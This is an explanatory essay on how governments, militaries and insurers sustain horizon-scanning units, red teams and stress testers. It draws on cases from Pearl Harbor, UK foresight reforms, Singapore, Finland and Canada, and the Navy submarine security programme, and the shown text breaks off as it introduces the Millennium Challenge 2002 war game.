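# How institutions keep dedicated teams planning for discontinuous scenarios

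## What is a team for discontinuous scenarios, and why is it hard to keep?

Many governments, armed forces, central banks and insurers pay a small group of people to think about events that would break the organisation's normal plans, such as a surprise attack, a banking collapse, a hurricane larger than any on record or, more recently, very rapid progress in artificial intelligence. Each is a discontinuous scenario, meaning a possible future that breaks with past trends, so that plans built on those trends fail. The Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 is the classic case, because it came as a surprise even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's secret messages.

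These teams exist to challenge the business-as-usual assumption, the unstated belief that the near future will resemble the recent past. The belief is hard to dislodge because it is usually correct. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) retells a story about a man who retired from the research department of the British Foreign Office after serving from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." At one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

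His two errors involved what risk analysts call tail risk, the chance of a very unlikely and very costly outcome. Engineers and insurers usually express such a chance as a return period, the inverse of the event's yearly probability. The US Geological Survey's *100 year flood* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so two can occur in consecutive years. By the same rule, a 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance each year.

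Four kinds of team do most of this work. Horizon scanners run an organised search for early signs of change that could matter to their organisation. A scanner in a health ministry, for example, might flag a handful of unexplained pneumonia cases abroad. Red teams challenge the plans and assumptions of the organisation that set them up, and officials often call a standing one a red cell. This definition of a red team follows the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Pentagon's outside advisers. The review's longest-running example is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in the Navy's own missile submarines since the early 1970s.

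Central bank stress testers calculate what a severe imagined event, such as mass unemployment and a collapse in house prices, would do to a bank, an insurer or a whole financial system. Supervisors sometimes run an exploratory scenario, which has no pass mark and is meant only to show how firms would behave. Catastrophe modellers, who work mainly for insurers, simulate many possible disasters on computers to estimate how often losses of each size will occur. For example, a hurricane model gives an insurer the yearly chance that storms in Florida will cost it more than a billion dollars.

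People often confuse red teams with devil's advocates. A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe, such as a director told by the chair to oppose a merger. The Defense Science Board uses the term more loosely. Its example is a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld, whose members examined the same data on ballistic missile threats as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions, which they may well have believed.

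### Noticing, judging and getting someone to act

An organisation needs people to notice that an event is possible, judge how likely it is, and get someone with authority to act on it. People who are good at one of these jobs may be poor at the others, and a failure at any of them leaves the organisation equally exposed.

In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed what American officials knew before the attack, drawing largely on the 39 volumes of the congressional inquiry. She concluded that the United States had never had such complete intelligence on an enemy. Yet officials failed to notice the threat to Pearl Harbor, and nobody put it on the last lists of likely Japanese targets. The signals that mattered were hard to judge because far more signals pointed elsewhere, towards Siberia or the south, and because American forces had already gone on alert in June,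 July and October 1941. The few officials who saw the decoded messages saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret them the same way.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant a fixation on familiar dangers rather than likely ones. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints another part of the foreword, where Schelling's list of causes includes a contingency that everyone thinks is somebody else's job, and an official who waits to be certain before acting and becomes certain too late. A dedicated team directly addresses the first cause but does much less about the second, since the official who waits is usually outside the team.

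Wohlstetter's gloomier conclusion was that planners must learn to live with uncertainty because no intelligence system will remove it. L. B. Kirkpatrick, in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, admired the study but thought that the postwar growth of American intelligence had removed many of the weaknesses she described. Betts, writing after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, sided with Wohlstetter and went further. In a passage Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, he wrote that the people who collect raw information have seldom made the crucial mistakes, the analysts who write finished reports have occasionally made them, and the decision makers who read the reports have made them most often.

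The Israeli case shows why accuracy is not enough to persuade colleagues after a false alarm. In May 1973 Israel's commanders rated an attack as more likely than they would in October, and no attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. According to Betts, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so he could not sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. The historical evidence for this account is thin, because it rests on a personal communication from one scholar, Michael Handel.

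Betts concluded from cases like this that reorganisation cannot prevent such failures, and that the reforms governments adopt after a disaster fade. This may be too strong, because Wohlstetter and Betts both studied warnings that came before a catastrophe, and scholars seldom write books about warnings that leaders were right to dismiss. Their work explains how warning fails, but not how often. One device that later reformers have favoured is the trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to take a set action once it is met, such as a rule that a town evacuates when the river passes a marked height.

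### Why good teams look useless

Suppose a team correctly warns that an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of it happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly chance. That is 3.9% over a manager's four-year term and 18% over twenty years. LWDD, a Florida drainage district, uses the same calculation to tell homeowners that a house in the 100-year flood plain has a 26% chance of flooding during a thirty-year mortgage.

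| Yearly chance | Within 4 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1 in 10) | 34% | 88% | 96% |
| 2% (1 in 50) | 7.8% | 33% | 45% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 3.9% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 2.0% | 9.5% | 14% |

These figures hold if the yearly chance stays constant and one year's outcome does not affect the next. A manager who funds the team for one term has a 96% chance of leaving without seeing the event. The chance that none of five successive managers sees it is 82%. Each could then truthfully say that the team warned of something that did not happen.

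Watching for more kinds of events helps somewhat. A team that watches for ten unrelated events, each with a 1% yearly chance, has a 33% chance of seeing at least one in a four-year term. But the expected number is only 0.4, so on average more than nine of the ten warnings will still look wrong when the manager leaves. Elazar's trouble in 1973 began with a single warning that looked wrong.

A sponsor also learns very little from quiet years. Suppose the team puts the yearly chance of an event at 1%, a sceptical colleague puts it at 0.1%, and the sponsor thinks each is equally likely to be right. Twenty years without the event would have an 82% chance if the team was right and a 98% chance if the colleague was, so after 20 quiet years the sponsor should favour the colleague by only about 55 to 45. The sponsor would need about 325 quiet years to be 95% sure that the colleague was right, but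 in practice people draw that conclusion much sooner.

Hydrologists estimate flood probabilities from every annual peak flow measured at a gauge, as USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains. Teams that plan for unprecedented events have no such record, and better statistics cannot fully replace it. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) examines the probability that the next outcome will be of a kind absent from a sample of past outcomes. It proves that no method can estimate this probability to within a given proportion of its true value for every possible distribution. The estimator has to add an assumption about how quickly the probabilities of rare outcomes fall away. So anyone who puts a number on something that has never happened relies on an assumption from outside the data, which a colleague who dislikes the number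 can always attack.

A team's successes can also be hard to see. The American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo pointed out in *Warning Intelligence* that warning successes may go unnoticed even inside the government, because nobody can usually prove that a good forecast averted a disaster. Betts cites a related argument by the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts look like alarmists, even though their warning prevented the attack.

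### Who pays and who gains

The sponsor pays for the team this year, but most of the benefit may come after the sponsor has left. If the team's work leads to a protective measure that lasts twenty years, the whole cost of starting it falls on one budget, while a manager with a four-year term benefits for only four years. Elected officials may have even less incentive to prepare. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars in future damage, so voters were encouraging the less effective use of money.

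However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor published in 2022, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness funding than legislators typically think. The two findings may be compatible, since a voter can favour preparedness when asked about it and still forget it when voting. If legislators are mistaken about their voters, better information would ease the problem, but until they get it, they will base spending on what they currently believe.

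Inside firms, people cut preventive work under pressure for a similar reason. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of process improvement, in industries from cars to chemicals. Managers who fell behind on output told staff to work harder, and staff found the time by skipping maintenance and improvement. Output rose at once, but the damage came later because machines and routines take a while to decay. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period". By the time it ended, the shortfall seemed to require still more effort on production. Closing a planning team probably brings a much longer grace period, because the salaries stop immediately, and the table above gives the odds that anyone notices the loss within a given term. This is an analogy that Repenning and Sterman did not test.

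The organisation theorist James March made the general argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation, refining what an organisation already knows how to do, from exploration, searching for new possibilities. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later and occur further from the people who explored. Since people repeat what visibly works, getting better at familiar work makes it more attractive, and exploration shrinks without anyone deciding to reduce it. March thought such learning was likely to be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

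Colleagues also put pressure on the team, because the flaws it finds are in their plans. Wohlstetter's most glaring example of rivalry before Pearl Harbor was between the Navy's war planners and its intelligence staff. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who held that in almost every organisation outside scholarship, departmental rivalries and established doctrine eventually prevail over intelligence.

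### Closure, capture and marginalisation

Under these pressures a team can fail in three ways. The most obvious is closure, when the sponsor ends the funding or moves the staff to other work. Capture is harder to see from outside, because the team keeps publishing but comes to say what the organisation it challenges wants to hear. The Defense Science Board noted that a red team can do this to itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. The third is marginalisation, when the team keeps its independence but nobody acts on its work. Elazar was close to a one-man example of this in October 1973, and Wohlstetter's own study was nearly marginalised too. According to *Roberta Wohlstetter*, from RAND, the research institute where she worked, the Pentagon at first classified the manuscript, so that she could neither release nor read it, but later relented.

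March built a simulation that helps explain why capture and marginalisation both do damage. Fifty simulated people hold beliefs about thirty either-or facts, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs that starts out blank. In each period, people adopt the code's beliefs at some rate, which March called socialisation, and the code moves towards the majority view among members who hold more correct beliefs than the code. Over 80 runs, the organisation ended with the most knowledge when the code updated quickly and members adopted its beliefs slowly. When members adopted them quickly, everyone soon agreed, even on errors, and no dissenters remained to correct the code.

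In those terms, a captured team has absorbed the code too fast, and a marginalised one faces a code that adapts too slowly. The members in March's simulation start with random beliefs and have no budget to cut, so it has no bearing on closure and is not evidence about particular institutions. It does suggest that fixing only one of the two failures does little good, because a team is useful only if it disagrees with the leadership and the leadership sometimes changes its mind.

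The obvious ways to protect a team conflict with each other. Moving it closer to the chief executive makes it more likely to be heard, but also easier to capture. Giving it a separate office and a guaranteed budget makes it hard to close, but leaders can then easily ignore it. Any arrangement for keeping such a team therefore has to protect it from closure, capture and marginalisation at once. A team's long survival is poor evidence that its arrangement does this, because a team that troubles nobody can last for decades.

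## Do governments act on what horizon-scanning units find?

Governments sometimes act on what horizon-scanning units find, but few people have shown this for a particular decision. The units have no power over policy, so their work matters only if a minister or official elsewhere changes a plan because of it. They are therefore most likely to fail by being ignored, which can go unnoticed for years because they still publish reports, train staff and hold workshops.

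The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025) repeats a 2013 definition under which horizon scanners look beyond the next election so that officials can prepare and adjust policy. By that definition, a scan that nobody uses is incomplete. Practitioners elsewhere often call the whole activity "foresight" and use "horizon scanning" only for the initial search.

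### From signal to decision

The work usually has five steps. Scanners collect signals, such as a laboratory result, a new law abroad or an odd change in sales figures. They then sort them by how much each development would matter and how uncertain its course is. An ageing population matters a great deal but is fairly predictable, so planners can build it into an ordinary forecast. If a development matters and could go several ways, planners write scenarios, which are short descriptions of different futures. A common method combines the extremes of the two most important uncertainties to give four scenarios. Planners then test existing policies against each scenario to see which would fail, and hand the results to someone who can change the policies.

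One signal, big data, can be traced part of the way through British central government from testimony to Parliament. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, described the process in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), alongside Oliver Letwin, the minister then responsible. In early 2013 Heywood gathered ten or twelve permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, to choose topics. A previous minister had asked for a topic on emerging technologies, and the permanent secretaries added four more, including demographic change and the attitudes of young people. Officials from 22 departments and other public bodies joined the technology group. The programme picked nine technologies to examine, including big data.

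Officials were then to write scenarios for all departments to share, and each department would ask what they meant for its own work. Letwin hoped that combined records would let the state treat a patient who needs both medical and social care as one person. He also worried about privacy and failed computer projects, which could serve as the two uncertainties in a set of scenarios. In two of the four resulting futures, patients would refuse to share their records, so a department planning a combined service would need a version that worked without shared records.

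The available evidence stops at the point where the findings were handed over. Heywood told MPs in January 2014 that he would chair a meeting the following month on what the nine technologies meant for policy. A few weeks earlier Jon Day, the official who led the programme, had called big data a good example of a topic that had already had an impact. Neither Day, Heywood nor Letwin named a decision that had changed.

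Big data was also an easy signal to notice. Letwin said it took no genius to see it coming, so the case is better evidence about persuading departments than about spotting change. The approach had been tried before. In an earlier reply to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government reported that its scanners had identified eight potentially disruptive groups of technologies, which all departments were to take into account in the 2007 spending review. Spending guidance should be an effective way to pass on findings, because departments need it when they ask for money. Yet in 2014 Heywood still thought many departments had given little thought to emerging technologies.

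### Britain's repeated attempts

Heywood had commissioned Day to review horizon scanning across government in 2012. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and had used scanning work rather than produced it. The government accepted his recommendations in full, according to *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013). In the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), Day recalled a respected academic's estimate that governments had tried to revive such work nine or ten times since the 1950s and failed every time.

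Day did not list those attempts, but a timeline in the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) includes several candidates. In 1959 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, commissioned a secret study of where current policies would leave Britain by 1970. The study predicted that Britain would be dwarfed by the superpowers, fall behind the six members of the European Economic Community and struggle to pay for welfare and defence. Macmillan withdrew it from full Cabinet discussion because it was so gloomy. The School judges that the study was right about everything except Northern Ireland, where it failed to predict the return of violence.

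Later prime ministers set up central units that their successors closed. Edward Heath created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971, with an early warning system meant to get departments to share their worries about the future, and Margaret Thatcher disbanded it in 1983. Tony Blair's Strategy Unit took its final form in 2002, and David Cameron disbanded it in 2010. By the end of that year the Cabinet Office had one person left working on horizon scanning. The Defence Academy also closed its Advanced Research and Assessment Group in 2010 to save money. The School credits this group with warning of the financial crisis but does not describe how specific the warnings were. The government left the crisis out of its first National Risk Register in 2008.

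Day found plenty of skilled scanners, though he had expected a shortage. They worked in isolation, often on topics they had chosen themselves, with no particular reader in mind. They threw finished reports "over the wall" to policy staff, as he put it, and nobody followed up. Most of the rest of government did not know that the Ministry of Defence was producing *Global Strategic Trends*, a long survey that Day rated very highly.

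Day's remedy was to have Heywood's permanent secretaries commission the work and challenge the results. A second committee, made up of directors and led by Day, would support them, and groups of officials from interested departments would do the scanning. Day rejected a large central unit because he feared bureaucracy and groupthink. The Cabinet Office supplied about two full-time staff, while the existing Foresight programme in the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, had about twenty. Heywood said that if the meetings produced nothing that changed policy within a couple of years, the group would "quietly pack up and move on".

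According to UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views*, MPs on the Science and Technology Committee complained in May 2014 that the government's new horizon-scanning bodies consisted entirely of civil servants. They also criticised the programme for giving the Foresight Unit, which they considered outstanding, only a marginal role. The committee attributed the unit's weak influence on policy largely to its location in the business department and wanted the whole Government Office for Science moved to the Cabinet Office.

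The MPs' two arguments were in tension, since they thought the unit outside the centre had too little influence and the programme at the centre had too little independence. Moving the scientists inward would solve the first problem, but the MPs also needed outsiders to protect the work from conformity. Their "echo chamber" charge rested mainly on who sat on the committees. Day had told them in December that the programme had published nothing yet, so outsiders had no finished reports to check for signs of conformity.

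*Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, an early 2014 commentary from the School of International Futures, argued that scanning has value only if it challenges existing policy, and has an effect only if there is a mechanism for changing policy. The programme lacked both the challenge and the mechanism, because departments wrote the papers themselves and nobody had to respond to them. A formal mechanism would be hard to build, since it would challenge the authority of senior policy officials.

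The government accepted part of the criticism. In July 2014, it announced in the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* that it would merge the Cabinet Office's scanning secretariat with the Horizon Scanning Centre at the Government Office for Science, publish more and invite outside experts to challenge the work. MPs later found the merged team slow to publish and still saw no outsiders on the oversight group, according to Civil Service World's *Science cuts could undermine evidence-based policy, MPs warn*. Another committee of MPs reported in 2015 that scanning across government was "disjointed", and noted that a report eight years earlier had called for a more coherent approach.

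Today the centre of the British system is a team inside the Government Office for Science. *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* lists the office's services to civil servants as training, advice, networks, reports and technology scanning. It also states that everyone in the civil service has a responsibility to think about the future, which may leave nobody in particular responsible for doing so. According to its page on *Foresight projects*, the team chooses large projects by asking whether each could inform a significant, identifiable policy outcome and whether a government strategy that could use it is due. These criteria are a sensible response to Day's complaint about reports without readers, but the team applies them before a project starts, so they do not show what happened afterwards.

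The office gives similar advice to other departments. *Establishing horizon scanning functions in government* (2021) collects tips from a workshop of more than 100 practitioners, who suggested linking scans to existing processes such as risk management and timing them so they could influence decisions. The Cabinet Office's role has shrunk. By autumn 2020 its chief operating officer was leading monthly seminars for permanent secretaries on long-term issues, and the School found no equivalent of Blair's Strategy Unit.

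Letwin's best example of successful foresight also needs correcting, because the government was preparing for a kind of disaster it had already suffered. He told MPs that Britain has a barrier across the Thames because someone noticed the rising sea and others acted. But ministers could learn from a flood that had killed more than 300 people in eastern England in 1953. The Thames Barrier has also been in operation since 1982, eleven years before the government announced its national Foresight programme.

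### What the 2021 comparison found

The School of International Futures, which advises governments on foresight, carried out its 2021 study for the Government Office for Science to learn what keeps foresight going across a whole government. Its researchers narrowed a list of 17 cases to eight countries: Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They then reviewed published material, interviewed practitioners and held a workshop with more than thirty experts.

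The researchers chose the countries by scoring each from 1 to 5 on similarity to Britain, level of activity, impact and innovation. They based the scores on what the School knew before the interviews, and they describe them as subjective. The impact score included whether foresight work could survive a change of government, so it mixed influence with longevity. Every country chosen scored at least 3 for impact, and South Africa, which scored 1, was not chosen. Selecting supposed successes is a reasonable way to find examples worth copying, but it cannot show which features caused the success, because failed units may have had the same ones.

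The researchers grouped what they found under four headings:

- **Culture:** scanners involve policy officials in the work instead of sending them finished reports.
- **Processes:** a few large, regular exercises give officials a common starting point.
- **Structures:** seven of the eight countries have a unit at or near the centre of government, with others in departments.
- **People:** training, promotion and senior champions keep the skill alive.

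No country had every feature, and the researchers thought that none was sufficient alone.

Some governments schedule foresight reports around terms of office or changes of leadership. Finland's government writes a report on the future in every parliamentary term. The US National Intelligence Council published its *Global Trends* reports, which its Strategic Futures Group worked on, between a presidential election and the inauguration. The US Coast Guard runs a scan that produces a report for each new commandant, who then issues a strategic plan. A new leader has not yet defended the old plan, so this may be the best time to question it.

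Legal duties have a weaker record. Since 1974 nearly all standing committees of the US House of Representatives have been required to make forecasts in their own fields, but people the School interviewed said that very few do so and that nobody holds the others to account. In 2020 New Zealand introduced a more specific duty, requiring every department head to publish a briefing on long-term risks and opportunities every three years.

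According to the study, evidence of impact is limited. Policy officials told the researchers that they valued foresight, but it was much harder to show that a piece of work had directly changed a policy. Part of the difficulty is that no one can tell whether preparing for a possible future helped until that future arrives. Even a warning that comes true may have changed little. Many governments had identified pandemics as a major risk before 2020 but failed to act.

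Units therefore rely on indirect measures of their influence. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight unit, counts requests for its work, asks users how much they value it and treats its continued existence as a sign of influence. When an MP asked in 2013 how much work Britain's Horizon Scanning Centre did, Sir Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, said it had trained more than 100 officials in about eighteen months and that its toolkit had more than 530 users, though he wondered whether the toolkit count was a useful measure. Such figures can show that a unit is busy, but a captured unit might score well on all of them, because officials are happy to request reports that agree with them.

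The clearest link to policy in the study comes from the Netherlands, where a 2018 public health foresight study provided the basis for the government's national health policy memorandum. Its "trend scenario" also became the baseline for a national agreement on preventing illness. A trend scenario extends current trends, so the officials were acting on the kind of future they already expected. The nearest example involving a less familiar future comes from the United Arab Emirates, where officials put on a mask that let them smell the air of a heavily polluted future city. The School reports that people credited the mask with a significant effect on climate decisions, but it does not say which decisions.

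### Does it help to sit near the head of government?

Singapore, Finland and Canada have each kept foresight work going for decades from different places in government.

| | Singapore | Finland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Centre for Strategic Futures | Committee for the Future, and Sitra | Policy Horizons Canada |
| Answers to | Prime Minister's Office | Parliament | Employment minister |
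| Route to decisions | Joint projects with ministries | A government report each term, which the committee answers | Steering committee of senior officials |
| Main weakness | Reliance on one champion | Overlapping bodies | No public comment on current policy |

Singapore's defence ministry used scenarios in the 1980s and opened a dedicated office for them in 1991. The government moved that office to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995, and the Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2010. The Centre's staff take on short-term questions as well as distant ones, because helping ministries with current problems earns support for the rest of the work. All civil servants receive some foresight training early in their careers, and related skills count towards promotion. One official, Peter Ho, achieved much of this, promoting long-term thinking through 34 years of government posts. The School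 warns that depending on a champion can make a system fragile.

Singapore also set up a foresight unit in its finance ministry in 2010 to build futures work into ministries' budgets. This looks like the mechanism Britain's programme lacked. However, the School also says it found no treasury that used its powers to make a government take a long-term view of investment, so the unit's mandate alone is weak evidence that it changed any spending.

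Finland's foresight system grew out of the economic slump of the early 1990s. Parliament had founded Sitra, a publicly funded body that studies future trends and pays for experiments, in 1967, but most ministries took up foresight only after the slump. Parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001. Its 17 members respond to the government's report on the future and use it to signal priorities for the next term. Sitra has its own funds and reports to parliament, so a minister who dislikes its conclusions cannot easily close it. The arrangement guarantees a discussion between ministers and legislators but does not oblige anyone to change policy. Some interviewees also saw competition between bodies with overlapping roles.

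Policy Horizons Canada grew out of a research secretariat in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. It became a foresight centre in 2010 and is still operating. According to its *About Us* page, it reports to the employment minister through the department's top official. A senior Privy Council Office official co-chairs its steering committee, which also includes three outsiders from universities and a think tank. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reported that its annual budget had risen by 6% to $3.8 million, including $215,000 transferred from two other federal agencies. The transfers almost exactly equal the increase, so the extra money probably came from those agencies rather than from a larger commitment by the cabinet.

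The same article shows the risk of publishing unwelcome futures. Policy Horizons had described a Canada of 2040 in which poor people hunt and forage on public land for food. It called this future plausible but not desired, while the newspaper treated it as a forecast of collapse. The unit does not publish comments on the government's policy decisions, so it can say that such a future is possible but not which current policies make it more likely. That restriction may help the unit survive, but it also makes its warnings much weaker.

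The School's own scores do not support the conclusion it drew from its interviews, that units closer to power had more influence. It gave Singapore, Finland and Canada the maximum of 5 for impact, though only Singapore's main unit is in the prime minister's office. The United Arab Emirates, where foresight sits in the cabinet's own ministry and has the prime minister's vocal support, scored only 3. The scores are too subjective to settle the question. The interviews support a narrower claim, that every unit needed a broker to carry its work to decision makers. In Singapore the broker was Ho, and in Canada it is the Privy Council Office. Officials in line ministries also complained that central units were remote from the daily pressures of policy and did not understand how hard their ideas were to implement.

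The opposing view is that closeness to ministers brings conformity. People often have in mind cases like Macmillan's shelved study, but that is an example of marginalisation, since its authors wrote what they believed and the prime minister kept it from his colleagues. The 2014 committee's theory of conformity was plausible, but the committee had no published reports to test it on. The School did not compare whether central or distant units wrote bolder reports. On this evidence, a foresight unit needs reliable access to someone powerful, but it is unclear whether that person must also be its boss.

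### Measuring changed decisions

To measure whether scanning changes decisions, evaluators would have to record what a department planned to do before it received a set of scenarios, then record a year later what had changed and why. A survey of reader satisfaction would not be enough. If half the departments received the scenarios a year before the rest, evaluators could compare the two groups and rule out changes that would have happened anyway. This would show whether departments had used the scenarios, though not whether the scenarios were accurate.

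In 2013, Day promised a light annual review that would judge the programme by its effect on policy and strategy, and said he would look again at the model if it had little effect in its first full year. Outsiders may never see the evidence for such a review. Letwin promised to publish the programme's evidence and scenarios, but would not commit to publishing how departments responded, because a response might reveal plans to foreign governments or commercial interests. That is a good reason in defence and trade, but it means the public often cannot check whether anyone acted on what the scanners found.

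## How does a red team stay independent and still get heard?

Horizon scanners often write for no particular reader, but a red team always has one, because it attacks a specific plan that has owners. The owners usually have to fix any flaws the team finds, and they also have the most reason to resent hearing about them. If the team keeps its distance, it may misunderstand the plan, and the owners can dismiss it as uninformed, but if it works with them every day, it may come to see the plan as they do.

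In its 2003 review of Pentagon red teams, a Defense Science Board task force concluded that running a red team well was largely a matter of "managing the tradeoff between independence and interaction". William Schneider, the Board's chairman, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

### Too close or too far away

The task force identified three types of red team. Surrogate adversaries play an enemy or a competitor, for example by breaking into a computer network or commanding the other side in a war game. Devil's advocates criticise a plan or propose an alternative, as a new Army unit was then doing with the Army's designs for its future force. Advisory boards of experienced people give a leader a judgement from outside the organisation's normal processes.

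The task force listed several other causes of failure besides capture and marginalisation. Some red teams do not take the job seriously, and task force members recalled that sponsors had rarely given them a clear objective when they served on such teams. Some have so little contact with the people they are challenging that they become just another outside critic. Others leak their findings, and decision makers then stop trusting them. A team that plays the enemy can also fail by imagining an enemy who thinks like an American officer, or by having too few resources to be a strong opponent.

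Over almost two decades, the Missile Defense Agency, which builds systems to shoot down ballistic missiles, had tried both separating red teams from its engineers and having them work closely together. Some teams had little contact with the engineers and described decoys and other devices that an enemy might use. The agency tested its designs against these devices but based the designs on threats that intelligence agencies had reported, so these teams had little influence. Other teams were meant to exchange detailed information with the engineers continuously and look for weaknesses in the design. The Board's impression was that this had been hard to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions.

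Proving a weakness did not guarantee attention either. In one long-running programme, groups of about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers tried to defeat American missile defences without classified information, using commercial software and ordinary machine tools. Several of their devices succeeded in flight tests. After more than a dozen such projects, the Board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence. It thought Donald Rumsfeld's 1998 commission on missile threats had probably had the greatest effect of any outside group. Congress had created it by law, which would have made its findings hard for the agency to set aside.

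Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, also came to think that a team's position in the organisation matters a great deal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a public conversation about the book, he recalled a Marine whose team worked in a separate room of a separate building and felt like they were at the kids' table. He said that teams too deep inside the organisation end up saluting and carrying out the mission. Zenko and the Board were both summarising what practitioners had told them, and neither measured the performance of teams in different positions.

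### The Navy's search for its own submarines

The Board's best example of a team that avoided both problems is the Navy programme that looks for weaknesses in American missile submarines. These submarines carry nuclear weapons meant to survive a surprise attack and strike back, so they deter an enemy only while it cannot find them. By the late 1960s officials feared that the Soviet Union might learn to track them, perhaps by a method no American had thought of.

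*APL's Submarine Security Program*, a 1992 history by Holmboe and Seymour, traces the programme to a 1968 memo by John S. Foster Jr., the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Foster wanted a separate line in the research budget for the submarines' survival. The Navy already paid people to hunt Soviet submarines, and having them also work on hiding its own would have been cheaper because the science was similar. But Foster feared that people doing both jobs would neglect one of them, and he expected separate groups to compete and do better work. The Navy set up the programme in stages between 1969 and 1971 and gave the technical lead to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

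The laboratory's team took each physical effect that might reveal a submarine, such as its noise or its magnetic field, and asked whether anyone could build a system to detect it. They listed what they did not know, planned research to find out, then built models and ran full-scale tests at sea. In 1974, for example, they flew instruments on a patrol aircraft to study magnetic fields in the ocean. They wrote up the result and stopped if a detection method could not work, and otherwise looked for a remedy in the submarine's equipment or tactics. They also returned to old ideas as technology changed.

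From the start, the team was told to consider what physics allowed, whether or not intelligence agencies had seen the Soviets do it. This removed a common objection to warnings about unprecedented events, that nobody has seen any sign of them. Rear Admiral R. H. Wertheim, who directed the Navy office in charge during the 1970s, summed up the rule in a sentence that the laboratory hung on its wall: "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat."

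The Defense Science Board credited the programme's long life to seven principles:

- a strong national purpose that people widely accept;
- stable and adequate funding;
- highly competent staff;
- access to the details of the submarines;
- freedom to criticise;
- a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies, without subordination to them;
- direct accountability to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme's management and can order corrections.

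The team needs stable funding because research at sea takes years. Its access means submariners cannot easily dismiss a finding as the work of people who do not know the boats. It needs the senior official because it can prove a weakness but cannot order anyone to fix it.

The red team at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, had no such official behind it. In the 1990s its six or seven members repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They reported this up the chain of command, but the agency could only send letters of correction or impose small fines, which arbitration reduced to almost nothing. A few months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the team worked with a local television station on another smuggling test at Boston's Logan airport, from which two of the hijacked aircraft later took off. The team's leader, Bogdan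 Dzakovic, became a whistleblower, and the federal office that examines such complaints agreed with him. The team was plainly marginalised, although Zenko cautioned in his Council on Foreign Relations talk that acting on its findings might not have stopped the attacks.

The Navy acted on the submarine team's findings. According to Holmboe and Seymour, exercises at sea led it to revise its tactical guidance, and in 1985 it created a companion programme to develop countermeasures to the problems the team had raised. By 1992 several of that programme's systems were moving into full-scale engineering development. After the Cold War the Navy had fewer missile submarines and more reason to worry about losing even one, and as the threat changed the team also worked on terrorism and security in port.

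The people who vouch for this success all have some connection with the programme. Holmboe managed it and Seymour was one of his managers. Foster, whose memo started it, sat on the 2003 task force that praised it, and the Defense Science Board had supplied technical oversight from the beginning. The findings are largely secret, so outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses were. They also cannot tell whether the submarines stayed hidden because of the team or because the Soviet Union never came close to finding them.

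The team was also less of an outsider than the seven principles suggest. The Navy office that first managed the programme had developed the submarines' missiles, and the Applied Physics Laboratory had belonged to the original missile team. Foster mainly wanted the team to be independent of the submarine hunters. The missile office had more reason than most red teams' sponsors to want bad news early, because an undiscovered weakness would have made its weapon worthless, while a discovered one brought money for a repair. Even the hunters benefited, since a way of finding American submarines might also find Soviet ones.

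### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a war game, Millennium Challenge 2002, that left its sponsors much worse off. The game took two years to prepare, cost $250 million, and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. Congress had ordered it, and the command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information would let American forces win quickly. The game was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, chose a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, to play the enemy, and announced that Van Riper's side could win.

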